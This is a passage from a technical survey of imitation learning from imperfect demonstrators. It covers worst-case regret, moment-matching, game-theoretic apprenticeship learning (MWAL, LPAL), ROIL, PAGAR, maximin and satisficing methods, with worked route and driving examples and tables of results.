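which is lowest at $k\approx0.553$. The worst case there is about 0.0056, compared with 0.02 for copying. At the fork, the learner had to toss a coin to hedge. Here it can steer by an amount in between, and because small errors cost so little, the compromise removes almost three quarters of the worst-case regret.

### Following a clairvoyant

Imitation and regret minimisation can coincide exactly if the expert is good enough. In *Follow the Clairvoyant*, Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2022) consider a linear system with a known quadratic cost and unknown disturbances, such as gusts of wind. Their expert is a computed policy that knows all disturbances in advance. The learner must act without this knowledge.

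They prove that, for every sequence of disturbances, the learner's regret against this clairvoyant equals its tracking error:

$$J(\pi,w)-J(\psi^*,w)=\delta_x^\top Q\,\delta_x+\delta_u^\top R\,\delta_u.$$

Here $J$ is the total cost, $\psi^*$ is the clairvoyant policy, $w$ contains the disturbances, and $\delta_x$ and $\delta_u$ are the differences between the learner's and the clairvoyant's states and inputs over the whole run. The proof completes the square as before, but for all the inputs at once. Both controllers face the same disturbances, so their states differ only because their inputs differ.

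In a one-step example, the state starts at $x=0$, the next state is $u+w$, and the cost is $(u+w)^2+u^2$. If $w=1$, the clairvoyant chooses $u=-0.5$, for a cost of 0.5. A learner that chooses $u=0$ ends at 1 with a cost of 1, so its regret is 0.5. Its state and input each differ from the clairvoyant's by 0.5, so the tracking error is $0.25+0.25=0.5$.

The equality fails once the clairvoyant is constrained. If its input can't exceed 0.25 in size, it picks $-0.25$ and its cost is 0.625. The idle learner's regret is now 0.375, but its tracking error is only 0.125. At a constrained optimum the cost still has a nonzero slope, so moving away from it changes the cost by a linear term that the tracking error omits. The equality still holds if only the learner is constrained. It also fails if the tracking error uses different weights from the cost.

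When the two objectives differ, tracking may still be the better choice. Martin and colleagues tested both on an unstable system with three states, two limited inputs and a horizon of 30 steps. The benchmark was a constrained policy that was given five disturbances in advance. On 1,000 disturbance sequences that pushed this policy close to its limits, the controller designed to minimise worst-case regret had a tracking error almost 20% higher than the tracking controller's, and a control cost almost 10% higher. These figures are averages over selected hard cases, so they don't contradict the regret controller's worst-case guarantee.

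Both designs are convex problems, and the tracking version is a semidefinite programme. They require the engineer to know the dynamics and the cost, so the equivalence doesn't help an observer learn from a person whose cost is unknown and whose actions may be wrong.

### Matching costs or action values

If the cost is unknown, a learner can try to match the expert on every cost it considers possible. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes many imitation methods this way. A moment is the average of some function over the states and actions that a policy visits. An adversary picks the function whose moment makes the learner compare worst with the expert, and the learner tries to pick a policy that keeps this difference small.

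The function can be a cost for single steps, used to compare whole runs of the learner and the expert, or a Q-function, used to compare their actions in the same states. Those states can come from the expert's recordings, as in SPOIL, or from the learner's own runs, as in OVI. The choice determines what data the learner needs and how its errors grow over a task of $T$ steps. In the table, $\epsilon$ is the worst remaining difference per step, after scaling the functions to a common range.

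| What the learner matches | What it needs besides recordings | Bound on the gap to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of whole runs | The environment or a simulator | Proportional to $\epsilon T$ |
| Action values in the expert's states | Nothing | Proportional to $\epsilon T^2$ |
| Action values in the learner's states | The environment and an expert who answers questions | Proportional to $\epsilon HT$ |

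The extra factor of $T$ in the second row appears because one action can affect the loss at every later step. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff that the learner cannot climb back up after falling. Let $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, and suppose the learner falls with probability 0.1 at the first step. On the states in the expert's recordings, the learner's actions differ from the expert's only at that step, with probability 0.1, so the average difference over 100 steps is 0.001. But after a fall the learner incurs a loss of 1 at every step, so its expected loss is about 10. When the learner compares whole runs, the adversary can also count the time spent at the bottom. An average difference of 0.001 then allows a fall with probability of only about 0.001, and the expected loss is about 0.1.

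The number $H$ in the last row is the recoverability constant, which bounds the loss from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small $H$ means that the expert can quickly correct a mistake, such as a steering error in the lane-keeping problem. At the cliff, $H$ is about as large as $T$ because even an expert who answers questions in every state can't undo a fall, so the bound is quadratic again.

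The bound $\epsilon T^2$ grows quadratically with the task length $T$ when $\epsilon$ is fixed, so it is compatible with Foster and colleagues' finding that the loss from cloning need not grow quadratically. With $n$ complete recordings, a learner might still have a probability of about $1/n$ of making the wrong first move, however long the task is. Averaged over $T$ steps, this gives an $\epsilon$ of about $1/(nT)$, so $\epsilon T^2$ is about $T/n$, which is linear in $T$.

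Comparing whole runs gives the best bound but makes the learner's search harder. A tree with $k$ actions at each of $T$ steps has $k^T$ possible runs. When the states are given, the learner compares only $kT$ options.

An adversary can also correct a poor choice of imitation loss. The blog post *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) describes an expert that flies a simulated drone around trees, sometimes passing to the left and sometimes to the right. A learner trained with DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches, tried to match the average action and flew straight into a tree. When an adversary chose the losses, the learner swerved around the trees, because the functions available to the adversary let the learner focus on avoiding trees in either direction.

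All three guarantees measure regret against the expert. Swamy and colleagues also assume that the set contains the negative of every function in it. Any advantage the learner has over the expert under one function is then a disadvantage under another, so copying the expert is always among the best responses. These methods can prevent the learner's own errors from accumulating, but they give the learner no reason to correct the expert's errors.

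### When the learner cannot copy everything

Matching action values is still useful when the learner can't reproduce the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues tested this in four simulated control tasks, where the expert's neural network had 64 units in each hidden layer and the learner's had between 2 and 64. Behavioural cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI did best overall at every size. The tests used an approximation of OVI that learns one policy for all time steps, so they support the general idea more directly than they support the step-by-step algorithm.

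They also prove that the learner must ask the expert questions if its only guarantee is that its set of Q-functions includes the expert's. In one construction with three states and two steps, two actions have equal value but the expert always takes the same one. A learner that derives its action probabilities from Q-values can't distinguish the two and sometimes takes the other one. That action leads to a state absent from the recordings, so the learner has no data on what to do there. For methods of this type, the expected shortfall is at least 0.25 in one of two possible environments, however many recordings there are.

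*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) makes the related argument that a learner unable to copy the expert everywhere will make some mistakes, and must interact with the environment to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance.

### Training on the expert's measured cost

If the learner can observe costs during training, it doesn't need a worst case over Q-functions. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, introduced a method called AggreVaTe, which measures the expert's cost-to-go directly. Each training run has four steps:

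1. The learner follows its current policy up to a random time.
2. It tries an action.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the task.
4. The learner records the total cost from the trial action onwards.

After a batch of runs, the AggreVaTe learner uses all the data so far to train a new policy to choose actions with low recorded costs, which include the cost of a disaster such as driving off a cliff. DAgger instead treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell point out that a learner trained with DAgger might even drive off the cliff, because an expert who goes straight ahead from then on is easy to imitate.

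With enough rounds and data, its guarantee is

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is total cost and $\epsilon$ is the average regret of the best available policy on the collected data, measured against the action with the lowest expert cost-to-go. A poor expert weakens the guarantee, because $J(\pi_E)$ is high. But the bound also understates what the learner can achieve. By the performance-difference lemma, with $Q^E$ and $V^E$ for the expert's true cost-to-go,

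$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)=\sum_t\mathbb E_\pi\big[Q^E_t(s_t,\pi)-\min_aQ^E_t(s_t,a)\big]-\sum_t\mathbb E_\pi\big[V^E_t(s_t)-\min_aQ^E_t(s_t,a)\big].$$

Training makes the first sum small. The published bound omits the second sum, which is never negative and is positive whenever the expert could have done better by changing a single action.

At the fork, the measured costs are 5 for left and 4 for right, so AggreVaTe goes right and beats the expert by 1. In the lane-keeping problem, the expert with a gain of 0.6 has a true cost-to-go of about $1.024x^2$. A learner that minimises the current cost plus this amount uses a gain of about 0.506, and its loss compared with the best driver falls from 2.4% to about 0.01%. The expert's false beliefs do no harm here because the learner uses the costs the expert actually incurs.

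AggreVaTe can fail to improve on the expert when doing so requires changing more than one action. Suppose the expert gets lost after turning right and incurs a later loss of 3 instead of 1. The measured total loss for going right is now 6, so the learner goes left, for a loss of 5. A competent driver could go right with a total loss of 4, but AggreVaTe has no data from one.

An expert who is too good can also mislead the learner. Ross and Bagnell describe a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. The expert handles the short road easily, so its measured cost is low. If no policy available to the learner can stay on that road, the learner will still choose it and eventually fall. The guarantee still holds, but $\epsilon$ is large. The method also needs an expert who can repeatedly take over in whatever situation the learner reaches, which may be impractical with a human driver.

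### An adversary that chooses the demonstrator

Instead of being uncertain about the Q-function, the learner can be uncertain about what the expert would do. Chen, Monfort and colleagues, in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, let an adversary invent a demonstrator. The invented demonstrator must have the same average feature totals as the recordings but can otherwise behave in whatever way is worst for the learner:

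$$\min_{\hat\pi}\ \max_{\check\pi:\ f(\check\pi)=\tilde f}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\text{loss}(\hat s_t,\check s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learner, $\check\pi$ is the invented demonstrator, $\tilde f$ holds the recorded totals, and the loss measures how far apart the learner and demonstrator are at each step.

On the route menu, suppose the recordings show only that trips took 3 minutes on average. The demonstrator may always have taken B, may have taken A 60% of the time and C 40%, or may have used any mixture of the two. Let the loss be 1 whenever the learner takes a different route. A learner that always takes B has a worst-case loss of 1, because the demonstrator may never take B. The learner minimises its worst-case expected loss, at 0.625, by taking A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375.

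If the true expert satisfies the adversary's constraints, the learner's expected loss can't exceed the value of this game. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the features are rich enough that only the true policy satisfies the constraints, the learner minimises the true loss. The loss compares only the states that the learner and expert reach, so the two may have different bodies or dynamics. A robot that can't climb over barriers can learn from one that can. The multipliers that enforce the feature constraints act as cost weights, so the method also produces a cost function.

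In simulated grid worlds, this approach stayed closer to the expert's path than maximum margin planning did. It also predicted how a human operator would turn a camera during basketball games with lower error than several regression methods. The grid-world experts were optimal for costs that the features described imperfectly, so this experiment tested how the approach handles missing information about the cost more than how it handles expert mistakes.

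The original algorithm builds lists of policies for both players, which can become exponentially long. Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, let both players choose occupancy measures instead. For a loss that adds up over state-action pairs, the objective is then linear in each player's choice, and the game becomes a convex problem of manageable size. On their largest grid problem, this cut training time from 4,970 seconds to 881, with almost the same loss. They also show that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which the players choose distributions over whole paths and the loss is logarithmic.

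Bashiri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway with demonstrations from a noisy driver. Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum margin planning both got worse with more demonstrations, while the robust method performed well. However, for this comparison they computed an optimal policy from the robust method's cost weights, so the result is evidence that the recovered cost is good under random noise, but only indirect evidence for the hedged policy. A driver who makes the same mistake on every trip would put that mistake into the feature totals, and the adversary would have to reproduce it.

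More recent work uses "distributionally robust" for a different kind of uncertainty, about the transition probabilities. In *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025), an adversary changes these probabilities within fixed limits, and the learner minimises its worst-case difference from the expert's policy. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that already contains many policies, from which the learner selects one. Both weight the states by how often the expert would visit them under the altered dynamics. For any given dynamics, these weights don't depend on the learner, so a convex measure of disagreement stays convex in the learner's action probabilities. Training against the worst-case dynamics protects a learner whose car handles differently from the expert's, but the learner is still trained to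 match the expert's action in every state, even where that action is a mistake.

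## Choosing a whole policy by worst-case regret

Penalties on single actions compare the learner with the expert one state at a time. A learner that knows how the world responds to its actions can instead compare whole policies and choose the one with the smallest worst-case regret across all the cost functions still possible.

In the earlier route example, an optimal driver's choice of route B implied that $w$ was between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose roadworks close all the old routes and two new ones open. Route D (not the D of an earlier example) takes 2 minutes and has a hazard of 4, so it costs $4-2w$. Route E takes 4 minutes and has a hazard of 2, so it costs $2+2w$.

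| Choice | Cost at $w=0.4$ | Cost at $w=0.6$ | Worst-case regret against the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| E | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between D and E | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |

The coin toss halves the worst-case regret. A learner that first settled on one estimate of $w$ would have no reason to toss the coin, because at any single value of $w$ one of the two routes is at least as good as the coin toss. At an estimate of 0.5 the routes tie, so the learner might take either and risk a regret of 0.4.

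### Averaging policies without averaging actions

To find such a hedge over many steps, the learner needs an objective that a solver can minimise. Action probabilities are the wrong variables for this objective because they can make the learner's regret non-convex, as they did in the earlier example with two junctions.

The problem lies in how we average two policies. Suppose one policy turns right at the first junction and then takes the correct turn at the second. The other turns left at the first junction and never reaches the second, but would take the wrong turn there. Neither ever makes a mistake. If we average their action probabilities, the resulting policy takes the wrong turn on a quarter of its runs. If we average their occupancy measures, half of the runs reach the second junction, and all of those take the correct turn, because only the first policy ever goes there.

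In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) prove in general that if a learner picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout, some single ordinary policy has the same expected cost. The balance equations are linear, so the average of the policies' occupancy measures also satisfies them and is therefore the occupancy measure of such a policy.

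For a set $\mathcal C$ of possible costs, the worst-case regret against the best possible policy is

$$G(\mu)=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\Big[\langle\mu,c\rangle-\min_{\mu'}\langle\mu',c\rangle\Big].$$

For each cost, the bracket is a linear function of $\mu$ plus a constant, so $G$ is convex in $\mu$ for the same reason that the penalty on single actions is convex. $G$ stays convex if the expert's cost $\langle\mu_E,c\rangle$ replaces the second term.

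As before, the worst cost is easier to find when the benchmark is the expert. If linear inequalities describe $\mathcal C$, the learner can find it by solving a linear programme. When the benchmark is the best policy, the learner may have to check every corner of $\mathcal C$. This is easy in the problem with D and E, because $\mathcal C$ is an interval and has only two corners.

### A game over the weights

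Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) describes imitation as a two-player game. They were dissatisfied with Abbeel and Ng's method of matching the expert's feature totals, which guarantees that the learner's performance stays close to the expert's, even when the expert performs badly.

In their game, the learner picks a policy, an opponent picks the weights on the features, and the learner's payoff is the amount it saves compared with the expert. They assume that someone knows the sign of each feature, for example that extra minutes and extra hazard are never welcome. The weights are then non-negative and add up to 1, and the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst. With $f_i(\pi)$ for the total of feature $i$, scaled in the same way as total cost, the value of the game is

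$$v^*=\max_\pi\min_i\big[f_i(\pi_E)-f_i(\pi)\big].$$

Copying the expert gives a payoff of zero, so $v^*$ is never negative. Whatever the true weights are, the learner's cost is at most $\rho(\pi_E)-v^*$.

As with single actions, the guaranteed saving equals the expert's smallest suboptimality loss, here over all the allowed weights. It is positive exactly when no allowed cost makes the expert optimal. For example, the driver who spent 3 minutes on a route with a hazard of 4 could have taken B, which takes the same time with a hazard of 3. This driver's suboptimality loss was lowest at $w=0.6$, where it was 0.4. A learner can therefore guarantee a saving of 0.4 by taking A on 20% of trips and B on the rest, which averages 2.6 minutes and a hazard of 3.6.

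The learner can't guarantee any improvement on the driver with $w=0.3$ who takes B, because B is optimal for some allowed weights and so $v^*=0$. When the learner knows only the signs of the weights, it can use the game to correct an expert who accepts unnecessary minutes or hazard, but not one who strikes the wrong balance between them. If the learner also knew that $w$ was at most 0.35, it could take C and improve on B by at least 0.25.

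The method needs the signs as well. Without them, the learner has to include the negative of every feature. Syed and Schapire point out that this forces $v^*$ to zero and makes their method mimic the expert, like the moment-matching methods described earlier.

A direct solution of the game would need a column for each deterministic policy, and the number of those grows exponentially with the number of states. Their algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights apprenticeship learning), repeats a few simple steps:

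1. Find the best policy for the current weights, which are equal at the start.
2. Compute the policy's feature totals.
3. Multiply each weight by a factor that raises it, relative to the others, where the policy compares badly with the expert.

The learner then picks one of the resulting policies at random. The bound on the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples this bound but multiplies the bound for Abbeel and Ng's method by more than 100.

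Syed and Schapire tested MWAL on a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and often left the road. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced all of this, while MWAL drove at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road. However, MWAL behaved the same way when it had no expert and optimized for the worst-case feature weights. Knowing whether each feature was good or bad was enough to produce this behavior, and the bad demonstrations had no visible effect. A fast expert who had 1.1 collisions per second did influence the result. MWAL matched the expert's speed because driving more slowly would have scored worse than the expert on that feature, and at that speed it still had 0.5 collisions per second.

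### Apprenticeship learning as one linear programme

A year later, Syed and colleagues replaced the repeated game with a single linear programme, called LPAL. Its unknowns are the occupancy measure and one number $t$:

$$\min_{\mu,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle\mu,\phi_i\rangle-f_i(\pi_E)\le t\ \text{ for every feature }i,$$

together with the balance equations and $\mu\ge0$. Here $\phi_i$ lists the value of feature $i$ for each state-action pair. At the solution $t=-v^*$, so LPAL has the same guarantee as MWAL, and it returns one policy instead of a random choice among many.

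LPAL was also faster than MWAL in tests with optimal experts. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, LPAL reached 95% of the expert's performance in 11 seconds, compared with 1,128 for the fastest version of MWAL. On a 256-by-256 grid with 64 features, the times were 589 and 1,470 seconds.

For flawed experts, LPAL turned out to be worse than MWAL despite the identical guarantee. Syed and colleagues used three highway drivers, each the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. They then drew the true weights at random 10,000 times and averaged the total reward:

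| Expert | Expert's reward | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Since no policy could beat these experts on their best feature, $v^*$ was zero in all three tests, and improvement was not guaranteed. The gains came from how each method chose among policies with the same worst case. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL chooses badly among them.

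For example, suppose an expert takes a one-minute route with a hazard of 7, while route A also takes one minute but has a hazard of 6. No route takes less than a minute, so staying on the expert's route and switching to A both give $t=0$, and a solver may return either. MWAL would never choose the expert's route, because it always plans with positive weights on both features, which makes A strictly better. LPAL could also avoid it by solving a second linear programme that minimises the average of the features among the tied solutions.

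Researchers still use the game view. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) splits the regret of adversarial imitation learning into an error in learning the reward and an error in planning the policy. In the usual version of the game, the expert's policy is a solution. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds a term for the learner's uncertainty to the payoff so that the solution differs from the expert's policy. The paper offers only a conjecture that this difference helps the learner outperform the expert.

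### When the recordings misstate where the expert goes

LPAL needs the expert's feature totals, which depend on how often the expert visits each state. Recordings can misrepresent these frequencies. For example, a driving instructor might demonstrate only difficult junctions, or a researcher might ask an expert what to do in a list of unconnected situations. *ROIL* (robust offline imitation learning; Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the recorded actions and ignores how often each state appears.

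The method assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. It first collects every policy that takes the recorded action in each recorded state, whatever the policy does elsewhere. The occupancy measures of these policies satisfy $\mu(s,a)=0$ whenever $s$ is a recorded state and $a$ is not the recorded action. These are linear equations, so the set of consistent occupancy measures, $\Upsilon$, is convex.

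The true expert could be any policy in $\Upsilon$, and the true weights could be any vector whose absolute values add up to at most 1. ROIL minimises the regret against the worst combination:

$$\min_{\mu\in\Upsilon}\ \max_{\|w\|_1\le1}\ \max_{\nu\in\Upsilon}\ w\cdot\big(f(\mu)-f(\nu)\big),$$

where $\nu$ is the imagined expert. The inner maximum is awkward because it multiplies two unknowns, $w$ and $f(\nu)$. Such a bilinear function is not concave, so a solver that climbs towards higher values can stop at a local maximum.

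Doko and colleagues avoid the search by maximising over $\nu$ first. The result is a maximum of linear functions of $w$, so it is convex in $w$ and reaches its highest value at a corner of the weight set. With $k$ features, this set has only $2k$ corners, each of which puts a weight of 1 or $-1$ on a single feature. At each corner, finding the worst expert is an ordinary forward problem of computing the lowest or highest total of that feature that any consistent policy can reach.

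Call these totals $\ell_i$ and $h_i$. The learner then solves the linear programme

$$\min_{\mu\in\Upsilon,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(\mu)-\ell_i\le t,\quad h_i-f_i(\mu)\le t\ \text{ for every }i.$$

The solution stays as close as possible to the middle of each feature's range. It is the Chebyshev centre of the consistent policies, the point whose distance to the farthest of them is smallest. The circumcenter discussed earlier played the same role for a set of costs. The units of the features therefore matter. If consistent policies range from 20 to 40 minutes and from 10 to 16 on hazard, the minutes alone keep $t$ at 10 or more, so hazard can take any value in its range without raising $t$.

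This reduction depends on how one limits the weights. With 20 features, the set above has 40 corners. If each weight could range separately from $-1$ to 1, the set would have $2^{20}$ corners, or about a million. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the weight vector, every point on the surface would be a corner. Finding the Chebyshev centre is NP-hard for many common distance measures, but not when distance is the largest difference in any one feature.

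### Counterexamples in both directions

Doko and colleagues give an example in which matching visit frequencies fails even though the recordings show the correct action in every state. The example has two states, and each appears once in the recordings. In the first state, the expert's action nearly always keeps the agent there, while another action leads to the second state, which the agent can't leave.

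Behavioural cloning copies these actions and recovers the expert's policy. LPAL instead estimates from the recordings that the expert spends half its time in each state. To match this estimate with $\gamma=0.9$, the learner would have to choose to leave the first state with a probability of about 11% at each step, although the expert never does. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) has the same problem. It trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's and rewards the learner when its pairs are misclassified as the expert's. ROIL recovers the expert's policy exactly, because only one policy is consistent with a complete set of recordings.

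Their other example shows that one missing state can give ROIL a large regret. An agent starts in a state from which one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of $-1$. The recordings show the expert only in the good state. LPAL would use this as evidence that the expert chose to go there. ROIL does not, and without a recording from the starting state it takes each action half the time. At $\gamma=0.9$, its expected total discounted reward is 0 instead of 9.

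If the recorded frequencies are roughly right, one can restrict $\Upsilon$ to policies whose feature totals are within $\epsilon$ of the recorded ones. The learner's regret against the expert is then at most $\epsilon$ plus the largest error in the recorded totals, essentially the same guarantee as LPAL's.

Doko and colleagues compared the methods on a 40-by-40 grid in which each cell's colour determined the reward. When the recordings came from the expert's own runs, LPAL did very well and ROIL did well. In the other test, a random walker chose the states and the expert supplied only the actions. ROIL still performed well, but more recordings did not reliably help LPAL and GAIL, because the frequencies they tried to match were the walker's.

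The largest datasets had 10,000 samples for 1,600 states, or about six per state on average. With that much data, copying the recorded actions should also recover most of the policy, so the smaller datasets are a harder test of ROIL. The experts were always optimal. ROIL assumes nothing about the expert's quality, but it must repeat every recorded action, including mistakes. It hedges only in states with no recorded action.

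### Training against an antagonist

PAGAR, or protagonist antagonist guided adversarial reward, allows the learner to depart from the expert everywhere. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, start from the set $R$ of rewards under which the expert does well, and solve

$$\min_{\pi_P}\ \max_{r\in R}\ \Big[\max_{\pi_A}U_r(\pi_A)-U_r(\pi_P)\Big],$$

where $U_r$ is total reward. The protagonist $\pi_P$ is the policy that the learner will use. The antagonist $\pi_A$ is the best policy for the current reward, and its only purpose is to show how much better one could have done. In the example with D and E, the protagonist tosses the coin, while the antagonist takes E when $w=0.4$ and D when $w=0.6$.

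Zhou and Li prove that the problem is convex in the protagonist's policy if policies are averaged through their occupancy measures. In practice the protagonist, antagonist and reward are all neural networks, so the problem is no longer convex. The algorithm trains the antagonist and then the protagonist on the current reward. It then changes the reward to widen the gap between them, while penalizing rewards under which the expert performs poorly.

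A later version, *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024), gives conditions for success. It assumes that a task divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and calls a reward aligned if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. At its core, the argument compares the expert's regret with a margin. Let $\varepsilon$ be the expert's largest regret, against the best policy, under any reward in $R$. Suppose that, under every aligned reward in $R$, all policies within $m$ of the best are acceptable. If the learner can reproduce the expert's behaviour, copying has a worst-case regret of $\varepsilon$, and the protagonist's can't be higher. The protagonist must therefore be acceptable if $\varepsilon\le m$ and $R$ contains at least one aligned reward.

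Zhou and Li's theorem has more detailed conditions, partly to cover a learner that can only approximate the demonstrations. They expect these conditions to hold more easily for tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. An expert who meets the simple condition is already acceptable, so the argument shows when a learner will preserve the expert's success, but not when it will correct the expert's failure. Choosing a policy by worst-case regret has an advantage over methods that pick one reward from the set, since the best policy for a badly chosen reward may be unacceptable even if the expert was acceptable.

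The 2023 paper gives an example. An agent must visit each of two places with a probability of at least one half, so it has to choose one of its two initial actions between 50% and about 70% of the time. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward for only one of the places. The best policy for that reward always takes the same initial action, so it visits the other place less than 25% of the time and fails. The protagonist succeeds once $R$ is large enough to include rewards for both places. However, the candidate rewards are weighted sums of the two visits, and for any such reward, always taking one of the two initial actions is optimal. Both of these policies fail, so no candidate reward is aligned and the theorem doesn't explain the protagonist's success. The example is still good evidence for hedging.

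In the main experiments, agents moved through small mazes with randomly placed objects and saw only the area in front of them. With ten demonstrations, GAIL and a related method, VAIL, needed fewer samples to learn good policies when PAGAR was added. PAGAR with VAIL also learned much faster from a single demonstration. When Zhou and Li moved the learners to mazes with different layouts, PAGAR again did better.

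The gains were smaller on simulated robots. PAGAR matched an existing method with fewer training iterations, and it raised the average score on three of four robots when trained on fixed datasets. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the average rose from 80.8 to 92.9, but the original method's scores had a standard deviation of 17.6 over four runs. The demonstrators were competent throughout, so these results show that PAGAR helps with scarce data and ambiguous rewards but provide little evidence about how it handles expert mistakes.

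### Worst-case reward or worst-case regret

A cautious learner could also ignore regret and maximise the lowest total reward it might receive. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, apply this maximin rule over the set of all rewards under which the expert is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy. In their example, the expert takes the upper of two routes and $\varepsilon=25$, so both rewards below remain possible.

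| Choice | First reward | Second reward | Lowest reward | Worst-case regret against the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Top one time in three | 93.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 6.7 |

The three criteria give different answers. Syed and Schapire's game keeps the top route, because any other choice would do worse than the expert under the first reward. Maximin takes the bottom route. Minimising regret against the best choice gives the mixture in the last row.

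A drawback of maximin is that its choice depends on where each reward has its zero. Suppose both routes earn an extra 40 under the second reward. The expert's behaviour and every regret stay the same, but the top route's lowest reward is now 100 and the bottom route's is still 90, so maximin switches to the top. The modeller can't infer this constant from demonstrations and instead sets it, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how to measure the features.

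Maximin has the advantage on unfamiliar terrain. Huang and colleagues trained a maximin learner on an expert who had seen four of five types of terrain. In a larger map with all five, the learner avoided the unknown type. If crossing it could either lose or gain 1 compared with a detour, a learner that minimises regret would cross half the time. It would cross rarely only if the set of possible costs included serious harm. With a possible loss of 100 and gain of 1, for example, it would cross about 1% of the time.

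The same caution can make the learner miss opportunities. In another experiment, a cart balancing a pole could pass over two marked blocks. One expert had avoided the blue block, and no recording showed the yellow one, so the learner stayed in a narrow strip between them. After it also learned from an expert who crossed the yellow block, it moved over a wider area.

Maximin is also easier to compute for a general set of rewards. For a given policy, total reward is linear in the weights, so a solver can find the worst weights without checking the set's corners. Huang and colleagues prove that the maximin problem is solvable in polynomial time whenever the forward problem is. Their exact method is slow in practice, so they add an approximate one in which each player repeatedly responds to the sum of the opponent's past choices plus random noise. After $T$ rounds, the result falls short of the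 best guarantee by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt T$.

### Behaviour the demonstrator would accept

All these guarantees concern averages. The learner that improved on the driver with 3 minutes and a hazard of 4 took route A, which has a hazard of 6, on one trip in five. Someone who refuses any trip with a hazard above 5 would reject those trips, even though the learner does better on average.

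In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) aim for runs that the demonstrator would accept. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough rather than looking for the best. Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator accepts a run if its cost is below some threshold. The learner never estimates the cost or the threshold, which are unknown and may change with skill or fatigue. If the learner's run is at least as good as the demonstration on every feature, it costs no more under any non-negative weighting of the features, so it meets every threshold that the demonstration met.

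The training loss is the subdominance, which measures how far a run $\xi$ is from beating a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ on every feature by a margin:

$$\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,[f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)]+1\big).$$

The margin for feature $k$ is $1/\alpha_k$. With both slopes at 1 and the driver's wasteful trip as the demonstration, the loss is 3 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. The learner therefore always takes B instead of the mixture. The loss is convex in the features of the run. A variant uses the largest term instead of the sum, and with equal slopes $\alpha$ it equals $\max(0,\alpha R+1)$, where $R$ is the worst-case regret against this one demonstration.

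Demonstrations that the learner beats by the full margin add nothing to the loss, so poor ones stop influencing training without anyone having to label them. The number that still contribute gives a bound on future performance. If 10 of 100 do, the learner's behaviour should on average be acceptable for at least 90% of new demonstrations from the same source. The theorem behind this bound assumes that the learner has found the true minimum and that the achievable feature totals form convex sets, but the MinSubFI method trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, which doesn't guarantee a minimum.

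Shah and colleagues trained on 100 mostly poor demonstrations per task, and on recordings of non-expert people playing the lunar-lander game. The table gives average true reward. T-REX, the ranking method described earlier, used the same features as MinSubFI in these experiments.

| Task | Demonstrations | MinSubFI, online version | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 116 | 198 | 199 | 200 |
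| Lunar lander | 113 | 268 | 195 | 256 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,470 | 2,657 | 601 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,591 | 1,535 | 1,595 |
| Walker | 891 | 1,688 | 90 | 489 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 193 | −310 | −254 |

MinSubFI is the only method in the table that beat the demonstrators on every task. The result with human players matters most, because human errors are less regular than those of a half-trained program. That result also depends heavily on the version of MinSubFI used, since four other versions scored between −487 and 6 on the same recordings.

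A policy can match or beat demonstrations on every feature more often than another policy and still earn less reward. On the hopper, GAIL's runs did so 6.4 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration, compared with 1.6 times for MinSubFI, but GAIL earned less than half as much reward as MinSubFI. MinSubFI also relies on knowing the signs of the feature weights, as Syed and Schapire's game does, and a demonstrator with the wrong balance between features is hard to beat on all of them.

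### Reducing the caution

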